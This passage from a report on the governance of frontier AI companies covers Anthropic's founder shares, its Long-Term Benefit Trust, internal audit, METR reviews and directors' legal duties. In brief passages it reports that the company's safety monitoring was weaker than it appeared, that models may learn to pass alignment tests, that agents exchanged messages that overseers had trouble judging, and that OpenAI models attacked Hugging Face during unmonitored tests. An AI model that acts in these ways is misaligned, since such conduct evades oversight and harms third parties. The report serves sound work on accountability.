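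| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

General votes cover shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust does not choose, so together the trust and the founders can pick the entire board. Anthropic warned investors in the filing that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. Issuing more shares doesn't dilute the founders' 50.1%.

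A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. All seven are still involved, so a majority is four. Chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, would need two of the others to agree with them. If no majority forms, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which in effect lets the other shareholders decide.

The Class F share disappears once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days. Until then, fewer people hold its power as founders leave. With three left, two people could control 50.1% of the vote.

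The founders also have about 240 million Class A shares each. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. On that estimate, the seven founders own about a tenth of the company. If they all vote the same way, they control at least 55% of general votes. Dario Amodei can also vote the shares of two charities under agreements that the charities can't revoke, according to documents attached to the prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

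Anthropic designed the founders' share to keep outside shareholders from pressuring the company. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported this aim before the listing, and The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking its shareholders to approve the plan. Those shareholders gave up a great deal of influence, presumably because they thought the founders would use it better or expected the company to do well regardless.

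### The trust's four seats

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 as an experiment. Only shareholders can elect, remove and sue a company's directors, so directors have strong reasons to put shareholders first, even when the company's decisions could harm people who own no shares. Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", with no financial interest in the company. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the number of directors the trust could elect would rise in stages from one of five to three. The board has since grown to seven seats, of which the trust fills four.

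This gives the trust power over the people who oversee safety. Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee, and the full board also reviews Risk Reports. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appears to have chosen both, so the founders can't remove either through a general vote.

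The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that trustees influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. If directors refuse to ask for a model to be retested, trustees can replace them but can't order the retest themselves.

The trust elects a majority of the authorised seats on the board, but its directors can lack a majority of the votes if some of those seats are empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in early October, reports that the board had only six members. The trust had chosen three: Liddell, Narasimhan and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. The other three were the Amodei siblings and an investors' representative. A fourth director elected by the trust had resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced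 him.

Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the board had split 3–3 over releasing a model, he could have decided the matter. He presumably couldn't have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied motion fails anyway. Narasimhan had joined only in April, so the trust's directors had outnumbered the others for a few weeks at most. An easy remedy would be to give the trust a deadline, perhaps 60 days, to fill an empty seat, and to suspend the tie-break until the seat is filled.

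The trust has had trouble keeping its own seats filled too. In late October it had four trustees and one vacancy. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Shah is the only one of the five original trustees who remains. (Christiano was another, and he now helps to oversee one of Anthropic's main rivals.)

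Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This criticism is reasonable because Anthropic intends the trust to include expertise in AI safety. Bernanke knows more than most people about how institutions fail, and the trustees' main job is to choose good directors, not to read test results. But they also have to judge how well those directors are doing, which is hard without someone who can recognise a weak safety test. Such a person would be a good choice for the empty fifth seat.

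### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic expected the trustees to agree to most changes to the trust, but the original design also included "failsafe" provisions. These allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power.

An earlier version of the company's charter, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, set high voting thresholds, though it has since been amended. One route required 85% of general votes, not counting the trust's own shares. Another required separate majorities in several classes of shares, including 75% of most voting preferred stock, the type that investors in a private company usually hold.

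The founders' new share has changed who can assemble a supermajority. They start with 50.1% of general votes. If a change needs a fraction T of those votes, the fraction of Class A votes they have to win is

(T − 0.501) / 0.499

The thresholds below are illustrative, except that the last one comes from the earlier charter.

| Votes required | Class A votes needed with the founders' share | Votes available without the founders' share |
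|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | None | 49.9%, too few |
| Two-thirds | 33% | 49.9%, too few |
| 75% | 50% | 49.9%, too few |
| 85% | 70% | 49.9%, too few |

Other shareholders therefore can't reach any of these thresholds without the Class F votes, even if they are unanimous. If the founders deadlock, however, the Class F votes follow the Class A split, so a change favoured by 85% of Class A votes would get 85% of all general votes. The founders need other shareholders' votes to reach a supermajority, but fewer than the table suggests, because some of the Class A votes are their own.

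A general vote may not be enough to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz, after reading the prospectus, concluded that the founders and employees can overrule it together. The employees' Class E shares are therefore far more important than their lack of economic value suggests. Rijo found that employees who go to work for a rival lose these shares, and with them their say in whether to overrule the trust.

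In June 2026, Fortune described a paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's. One key difference was that a supermajority of investors could end Anthropic's trust. That power gives investors some protection against reckless trustees. The listing changed who holds the trust to account, however, because public investors now seem to depend on the founders to use that power.

The founders' dominance is supposed to be temporary. Once their special share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL, which makes a quick takeover difficult. The trust will still elect most of the directors. Even if its Class T share passes to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors will have to follow the rules on the company's public purpose. (How far those rules bind directors is a separate legal question.)

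### Which criticisms of the trust survive

Most of the criticism of the trust predates the prospectus, and some is now out of date. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust on terms Anthropic had not published. It concluded that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

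Critics then tried to work out the terms from the charter. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* interpreted it to mean that the trust's special shares would last forever unless the trust itself chose to convert them, which would make the trust very powerful. In October 2026, loops reached a similar view of the newer charter and inferred that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Critics with the same public documents could therefore reasonably suspect either that the trust was powerless or that nobody could remove it, which was a strong argument for publishing the agreement.

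On October 22, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its prospectus, as Rijo reports. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them, but it took three years and a stock market listing for it to do so.

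The criticism that others can overrule the trust still holds, although the main threat now comes from the founders and employees rather than the investors. This is a worse position for a body meant to check the company's leaders, because the people it is most likely to restrain may also be able to overrule it. An investor revolt would probably have been about money, and the founders might have sided with the trust.

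The trustees' independence also remains in doubt, because Anthropic's board chose the first five and each later group has elected its own successors, so the founders' early influence may persist. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", but he also thought the founders' involvement might help preserve the mission. Anthropic could not fully avoid this problem, since somebody had to choose the first trustees and nobody outside the company had the authority to do so.

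*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the trust's designers as saying that the company can enforce the trust's terms, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The people the trust exists to protect, such as the possible victims of an AI disaster, can't enforce them unless they belong to such a group.

### Founder control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

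Founders often control the companies that compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to company filings from 2025, Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes at Meta with about 13% of its shares, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Elon Musk held about 79% of the votes at SpaceX with about 42% of the equity before it merged with xAI in 2026.

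| Company | Who can elect a majority of the board | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation, whose directors choose their successors | The attorneys general can enforce the 2025 agreements but can't choose directors |
| Anthropic | The LTBT | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | No other shareholder |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they agree | Other shareholders, only if the two disagree |
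| SpaceX | Musk | No other shareholder |

At Meta, outside investors have repeatedly backed proposals to give every share one vote, and Zuckerberg has voted them down every time. If he decided to release a dangerous model and the directors objected, he could replace them. Anthropic's founders can't replace directors on their own, which is a substantial advantage of Anthropic's trust. At Alphabet, Page and Brin might restrain each other, but nothing requires either of them to consider safety when voting.

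Anthropic's founders can give up shares more freely than Zuckerberg can without losing their influence over votes. His extra votes come from shares he owns, and those shares generally lose the extra votes if he sells them. Lichtenberg calculates that Anthropic's founders could each give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. They have pledged to give away 80%. A founder with little money in the company has less to lose from a bad decision, but also less to gain from a risky launch, which probably matters more for safety.

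Investors don't seem to mind founder control much. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter of the University of Florida, in which 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The comparison doesn't show that founder control caused the difference, because the most promising companies may be the ones whose investors will accept it, and it measures only shareholder returns, not harm to others.

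### Insulation from investors, and from everyone else

Shielding a company's decision-makers from investors is useful for safety because a delay costs the owners money, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. A founder or trustee who can ignore the share price for six months can more easily hold back a dangerous model. If Anthropic's public shareholders could elect the whole board, a rival's successful launch might lead them to demand that Anthropic launch its own model sooner.

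But a founder who can ignore investors can also ignore their valid objections. Investors sometimes notice that a chief executive is hiding problems, and they have the money to investigate. If nobody can remove the people in charge, the company depends on them to keep exercising good judgment for as long as they have the job, despite competition, illness, family quarrels and the prospect of enormous power.

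Anthropic's structure would face its hardest test if the trust and the founders disagreed. If the trust had filled all four of its seats, its directors could vote 4–3 to dismiss Dario Amodei for releasing a model that the safety committee wanted to hold back. The founders couldn't remove those four directors in a general vote, but they could ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. At OpenAI, about 90% of the staff took the chief executive's side within three days, but they had to threaten to resign, whereas Anthropic's employees would have votes.

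Anthropic's employees might use their votes well. Many joined because of the company's interest in safety, and they know more about its models than any trustee. But they also own shares, work for the founders, and would probably hear the founders' version first. A 90-day wait before any decision to overrule the trust took effect would give the trustees time to publish their reasons and answer questions from the staff. The vote should also be secret, so that employees can side with the trustees without their bosses knowing.

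## How the board checks what management tells it

Even a director whom nobody can remove judges the executives largely on information that the executives supply. In the hypothetical hacking-test case, the chief executive told the directors nothing false, but they never heard about the engineer's note. Schuett points out that executives may also tell a board what they think it wants to hear. Directors can get a second account from internal auditors, outside reviewers or employees who report a problem. Frontier developers have made the most progress on outside review and have barely begun internal audit.

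### The case for internal audit

Internal audit reports to the board, usually through its audit committee, so a worrying finding can reach directors without going through the executives whose work it concerns. Schuett suggests that auditors at an AI developer attend the meetings where staff discuss test results, and that they challenge interpretations that look biased. They would also ask how the company chose its tests and find out what other developers test for. In the invented case, the research team never tested for sabotage, and an auditor who asked about the choice of tests would have had a decent chance of noticing the omission.

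Auditors would also check whether the company follows its own safety framework or complies only superficially. Schuett expects some shortcomings to go unnoticed unless someone deliberately looks for them.

Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit with stronger controls, less fraud and better financial results. The studies mostly show associations, and well-run companies are probably more willing to pay for good auditors. He is also cautious about OpenAI's 2023 board crisis, because it is hard to tell what an audit unit would have changed.

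Internal audit also has drawbacks. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have added weeks or months to that work. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. The hardest problem may be skills, because few people know both auditing and AI. An auditor who doesn't know AI may confirm that a test report exists but not notice that the test was too easy. Schuett suggests hiring both auditors and AI experts and training each group in the other's field.

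### How it could work in practice

Gomez, Buick and colleagues turn this argument into practical choices in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). They distinguish three levels at which auditors can work.

| Level | Example of what auditors check | How fast the findings go out of date | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether a hacking test reflects what the model can really do | Fast | High |
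| System | Whether monitoring catches misuse in the live product | Moderately fast | Medium |
| Governance | Whether the right people approved a release, with the right information | Slowly | Low |

Governance audits are the cheapest kind, but they can mislead directors if nobody checks the technology as well. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit agency that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. It had risk registers and a policy for handling incidents, but its staff had left known security holes open.

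A system-level audit might have caught a failure at Anthropic. The company uses classifiers, automated filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. These filters did not run on chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Around 400,000 chats a day went unfiltered. An auditor who tested only whether the filters recognised dangerous requests could have approved them. A better audit would have listed every route people use to reach the models and checked that the filters ran on each one. Anthropic disclosed the failure itself in its August 2026 Risk Report.

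Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists when needed. A purely internal team protects confidential information, but outsiders may doubt its independence. A fully outsourced team looks more independent, but the company has to share more sensitive information with auditors who know less about how it works. A developer can still start with outsourced audit and build its own team later, as the British online bank Monzo did when it moved from fully outsourced audit in 2018 to a largely in-house team by 2024. Engineers who move into audit should wait before they examine controls they helped to build.

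The value of an audit depends heavily on what the auditors can see. They can confirm from policies and organisation charts that a control exists, but to find out whether it works, they need incident records, system logs and interviews with the people who use it. Professional standards distinguish "reasonable assurance" from "limited assurance", which auditors give when they have done less work or seen less evidence. Directors who receive limited assurance should ask what the company withheld. Companies can share even very sensitive material with safeguards such as secure rooms and time limits. In 2025, OpenAI gave Apollo Research, a safety research group, temporary access to the private written reasoning of two models so that Apollo could look for scheming.

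Audits are also slow. The profession's standards require a company to reassess its risks at least once a year, and their accompanying guidance recommends a review every quarter. Gomez and colleagues consider annual audits adequate for governance and for stable systems, with more frequent audits where a model or threat is changing quickly. An unscheduled "rapid" review takes six to eight weeks. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, AI time horizons grow by about 40% in eight weeks. Automated auditing can find problems almost immediately, but it is expensive to build, and someone has to check it.

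### One audit, from question to finding

Gomez and colleagues give an example of what directors could expect to receive. It begins with the company's risk register, where the misuse of a model for a catastrophic cyberattack is one of the highest-rated risks and is rising. The auditors trace, step by step, how such an attack could happen and mark the points where the company should be able to stop it. These include hacking tests, filters on the model's answers, customer monitoring and incident response.

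The head of audit then proposes a plan for the year, and the board approves it. Incident response gets 80 days of audit work in the third quarter because the risk is high and nobody has tested whether the company can respond. The auditors check whether staff could contain a confirmed case of misuse and repair the damage.

The auditors first read the response procedures and judge whether these would work if everyone followed them. To see what happens in practice, they then examine past incidents and drill results, interview the response team, and check the mechanisms for containing a model or returning to an earlier version.

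The auditors find that the incident logs don't contain enough of each conversation for investigators to work out what happened. In one case, the company's routine deletion schedule had erased important data before anyone looked at it. The auditors rate the finding "medium" and recommend keeping flagged conversations for longer, such as 90 days. Managers respond with a plan and a deadline, and make a named person in security responsible for the fix. The board also receives the finding, and the auditors will want evidence of the fix before they close the finding.

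The "medium" rating may be too low. A company that deletes the evidence can't tell how often misuse succeeded, so any reassuring incident figures elsewhere in the directors' papers are also doubtful. A director should ask how many earlier investigations lost data this way. The response team had little reason to volunteer the problem, and it might never have appeared in a management summary.

### Which developers disclose internal audit

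When Schuett argued in 2023 that frontier developers need an internal audit function, none of them seemed to have one. Two years later, Gomez and colleagues found that developers commissioned outside tests of particular models and held security certificates. But the researchers found little evidence that anyone was auditing the developers' wider governance or their compliance with their safety frameworks.

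Microsoft is the clearest exception, because its 2025 frontier framework comes under the company's ordinary corporate governance, including independent internal audit and board oversight. This is an advantage of being a large listed company, though the framework doesn't state how often the auditors examine AI safety or what they have found.

Neither OpenAI's Preparedness Framework nor Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets up an audit unit that reports to the board. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, and about once a year it commissions an outside check on whether it followed the main procedures. The outside check doesn't assess substance, so it could catch a late Risk Report but not a badly reasoned one. The EU's Code of Practice may push more companies towards internal audit, because the board or an equivalent body must receive the results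 of the assurance work that signatories arrange, though signatories can choose who does that work.

### How Anthropic chooses outside reviewers

Anthropic has gone further with outside review. Its policy requires reviewers of its Risk Reports to know how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead, and to have reasons to be candid. A firm that gets all its income from Anthropic and similar companies would not qualify. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there.

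Reviewers receive the report with almost nothing removed. They assess its evidence and reasoning, recommend ways to reduce the risks, and judge whether Anthropic had good reasons for cutting passages from the public version. They can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they protect confidential information.

On April 29, 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) the power to approve the choice of reviewers and to request a review of all or part of a Risk Report. It also promised the trust regular briefings. Anthropic only has to consult the board on the choice of reviewers. These powers suit the trust well because its trustees are not AI safety specialists and can now call on people who are. Executives also can't choose a friendly reviewer without the trustees' agreement.

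Unless the trust requests one, Anthropic must arrange a full review only when two conditions hold. First, the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Second, the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not properly judge the risk. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide that the second condition is met. That is a sensible safeguard, but Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

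The timing is also a weakness. Reviewers get the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so directors may wait 37 days for an outside opinion on a decision the executives have already made. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the trust see the report, and may eventually require this. It should require it for any model significantly more capable than the last one.

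### What METR found

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's August 2026 claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In February, the company had called it very low. The reviewers, who work at METR, tentatively agreed with the August claim, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

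When management reports that a risk is low, directors should care a great deal about why. Good safeguards may keep the risk low as the models improve. But if it is low only because the models can't yet do enough damage, each new model could weaken that protection, and the report could be out of date before the next one.

After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, Jurkovic and colleagues also concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's directors receive the full report, so they could have read the same examples, but they may not have realized what the examples implied. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

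METR had reached similar verdicts before. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but called several supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated research. It again agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a small staff survey as a negative one. An internal auditor could have caught that mistake before the directors read the report.

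A fourth review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed in November. It accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Such disagreements show why Anthropic shouldn't be the only judge of its thresholds.

METR has accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion four times while criticising the argument for it. Anthropic's staff may know more than they put in their reports. But it is fairly easy to be right about catastrophic risk while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, so the four agreements are not much evidence that Anthropic would notice when its conclusion stopped being true.

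Other developers have also given METR access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents.

### Access, redactions and independence

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give six METR staff company computers, desks, and almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors have. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analyses they publish, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

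Anthropic can still remove confidential details, and it soon did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. That is a good reason, since the assessment was about how much AI accelerates research, but it leaves the public having to take METR's word for much of the assessment. Anthropic's directors don't have to, so they should read the full version and ask METR which redactions it thought excessive.

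In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and entirely dependent on the company's permission. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's rules on conflicts of interest exclude housemates and partners, but not friends or people who share an office building. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

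METR can be useful to a board without authority of its own, though the bank comparison does make the arrangement look better than it is. The directors can already dismiss the chief executive, but they lack an account that the chief executive hasn't shaped. The company's power to end METR's access is a more serious weakness. Anthropic could fix this by letting the trust hold the contract, so that executives could not end it after a bad review.

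Even a fully independent reviewer would have trouble knowing what to check. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with an agreed accounting standard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to pass it. For now, directors should treat METR's reviews as expert opinions, which can be valuable, rather than as audits.

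Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI model, of the misalignment assessment. Claude may well spot mistakes, but the assessment is partly about whether models like Claude can be trusted, so directors should not count its review as an independent check.

### Reports from staff

Unlike visiting auditors and reviewers, employees see the work every day. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or under their own names, and promises to investigate, document its findings and protect those who report from retaliation. In March 2026, it published an updated procedure with more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal route is a good idea because many people who notice something odd aren't sure it breaks a rule.

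Reports normally go to executives, but the board's quarterly summary covers unsubstantiated reports as well as proven ones. This makes it harder for managers to hide a complaint from the board by dismissing it. The policy guarantees that a director receives complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer, but it has no such rule for complaints about the chief executive. Any employee should be able to send a safety concern to the chair of the board's safety committee, whoever it is about.

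OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets any employee report a suspected violation under the company's general policy on raising concerns, and commits OpenAI to investigating. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that, of the developers it assessed, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI did so after the press exposed restrictive terms in its agreements with departing staff. The framework doesn't name a director who receives reports or give staff a direct route to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). However, California's SB 53 requires large developers to share certain staff reports with their directors every quarter. Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, should also see these reports, since he is entitled to the same safety information as those directors.

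A reporting channel works best when someone knows that a colleague has broken a rule. The OpenAI team that saw agents exchanging messages in May 2026 instead had trouble explaining why this mattered. Schuett suggests that internal auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers. These auditors are more independent than managers and can handle secrets without taking them outside the company. They could also investigate a vague worry that no formal complaint would cover.

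### What outside ratings measure

Outsiders also publish scores for how well developers govern risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored 12 companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria in four areas, one of which was risk governance. Overall scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

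For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Governance and accountability is one of the six areas they grade. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ overall and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, got a D or slightly worse.

These scores help directors find promises that a company has not made. A developer that names nobody to approve a release loses marks, and a director can raise the missing items at the next board meeting. But a framework only describes what a company intends to do. When Anthropic received its joint top grade in the index, its bioweapon filters had been off in contractors' chats for about seven months. OpenAI got the same grade, and seven months later its models attacked Hugging Face during tests that nobody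 was monitoring. The raters could hardly have known about either problem from the documents they had.

A company can also raise its score by adding a paragraph to its framework, which costs much less than hiring an auditor. A developer with demanding internal checks, however, will score badly if it keeps them secret. Raters could learn more about what companies actually do by asking each one how many audit findings are overdue, how many of its outside reviewers' recommendations it has carried out, and how long it takes to answer a report from staff. The directors should already have those figures, and a company that can't produce them probably isn't giving them to its board.

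## Legal duties and personal accountability

Directors who never ask for such figures run little legal risk, even if something later goes badly wrong. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated, requires directors to try in good faith to oversee the company, but shareholders who sue over poor oversight rarely win. The new AI laws in Europe, California and New York fine companies, not the people who run them. British banking regulation goes much further in holding individual executives responsible, though there is little evidence about its effects.

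### How the Caremark duty developed

In 1963, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that directors with no cause for suspicion didn't have to set up a "corporate system of espionage" to catch wrongdoing by employees. The state's Court of Chancery read that ruling narrowly in a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over accusations that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. Shareholders had sued the directors for letting it happen. The judge approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but he wrote that a board must make sure the company has a reporting system that will give directors the right information in time.

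Shareholders enforce this Caremark duty through derivative suits, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. They must first ask the board to sue, unless they can show that too few directors could consider the request impartially.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the standard ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006). The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions, including those of two men running a Ponzi scheme. The court held that directors are liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. In both situations, they are liable only if they knew they weren't doing their job.

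Shareholders of the bank AmSouth lost their suit against its directors, although a federal agency had found that the bank's anti-money-laundering programme "lacked adequate board and management oversight". The shareholders conceded that no warnings had reached the board. Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) explains that directors aren't liable merely because a reporting system failed.

The court also treated bad-faith oversight as disloyalty, not carelessness. A Delaware company's charter can protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty. Shareholders therefore have a lot to prove, but a director who loses may have to pay damages personally.

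### Listeria at Blue Bell

The best-known successful use of the duty involved Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream company. It had about $850 million in annual revenue, according to Foley & Lardner's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards*. In early 2015, its ice cream infected customers with the bacterium listeria, and three people died. Blue Bell recalled every product and shut down production.

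Managers at Blue Bell Creameries had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, according to VanHofwegen's case brief *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Jack Marchand, a shareholder, used his legal right to inspect company documents and found no sign in the board's minutes that directors had discussed the reports. His lawyers based their complaint on those documents, as Chimicles Schwartz Kriner & Donaldson-Smith's *Blue Bell Creameries USA, Inc* recounts.

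The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim, partly because managers had kept the board informed about operations in general. In June 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived it. The judges had to assume that Marchand's allegations were true, and the allegations described a board with no system for overseeing food safety. The board had no food safety committee, and the law firm Troutman notes that it also had no regular time for discussing the subject and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers gave the directors only the favourable information.

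Blue Bell's defenders pointed out that the company had to follow food safety regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. The court didn't accept this as evidence of board oversight. *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout* (Spivey, Phillips and Pryor, 2019) stresses this point to other food companies. Directors have wide freedom to design an oversight system, but they must "make a good faith effort—i.e., try", as quoted in *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019).

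The case also depended on whether one director, a former finance chief who had worked at Blue Bell for 28 years, was independent of the founding family. The lower court had counted him as independent, which gave the board an independent majority of one. The Supreme Court disagreed. The family had advanced his career and led a fundraising campaign for a college that named a building after him, and the judges doubted that he could decide impartially whether to sue one of its members.

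The ruling only allowed the case to continue. Marchand died in 2022, and his estate took over, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability*. The trial ended in March 2026 and was the first Caremark trial to finish, since an earlier one against Mark Zuckerberg and other Meta leaders had settled on its second day. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would probably win, although their testimony about how the board learned of problems had "raised the court's eyebrows".

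Andy Kollman, Blue Bell's quality control manager at the time of the outbreak, testified that the company found possible listeria in its products in 2011. The chief executive at the time then stopped further testing and had the ice cream sold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026). If that is right, a better reporting system might not have solved the problem, because a director who asked for test results would have found few. An AI board should therefore ask which tests management has cancelled, and why.

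That chief executive, Paul Kruse, faced criminal liability much sooner. Blue Bell agreed to pay $19.35 million in 2020, and prosecutors charged Kruse with seven felonies over alleged efforts to hide the contamination from customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in 2023 Kruse agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanour and pay $100,000. The Texas Lawbook notes that this offence, distributing adulterated food, requires no proof of knowledge or intent. AI executives face no comparable offence under California's or New York's frontier AI laws.

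### McDonald's and the duties of executives

Until 2023, it was unclear whether Delaware's oversight duty also covered executives. Shareholders of McDonald's had sued David Fairhurst, its head of human resources, for ignoring widespread sexual harassment. Employees had filed coordinated complaints and walked out in 30 cities, and Fairhurst was himself accused of harassing staff. Laster (2023), in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, held that executives owe the same duty as directors, though usually only within their own area. Executives must deal with serious warnings or report them upward, and they can't dismiss credible evidence of lawbreaking just because it falls outside their area.

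This rule matters for AI because executives are much more likely than part-time directors to know about a danger. Shareholders must still prove bad faith, so a head of research who deliberately kept a string of alarming results from the chief executive and the board could be liable, but one who misread them would not be.

Five weeks later, the same judge dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors, who had made a good-faith effort to respond. The shareholders had argued that these directors couldn't fairly decide whether to sue Fairhurst because they faced liability themselves. Clearing the directors defeated that argument, as Laster (2023) explains in *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1*, so the judge also dismissed the claim against Fairhurst and the shareholders got nothing from him.

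### Why claims fail, and why minutes matter

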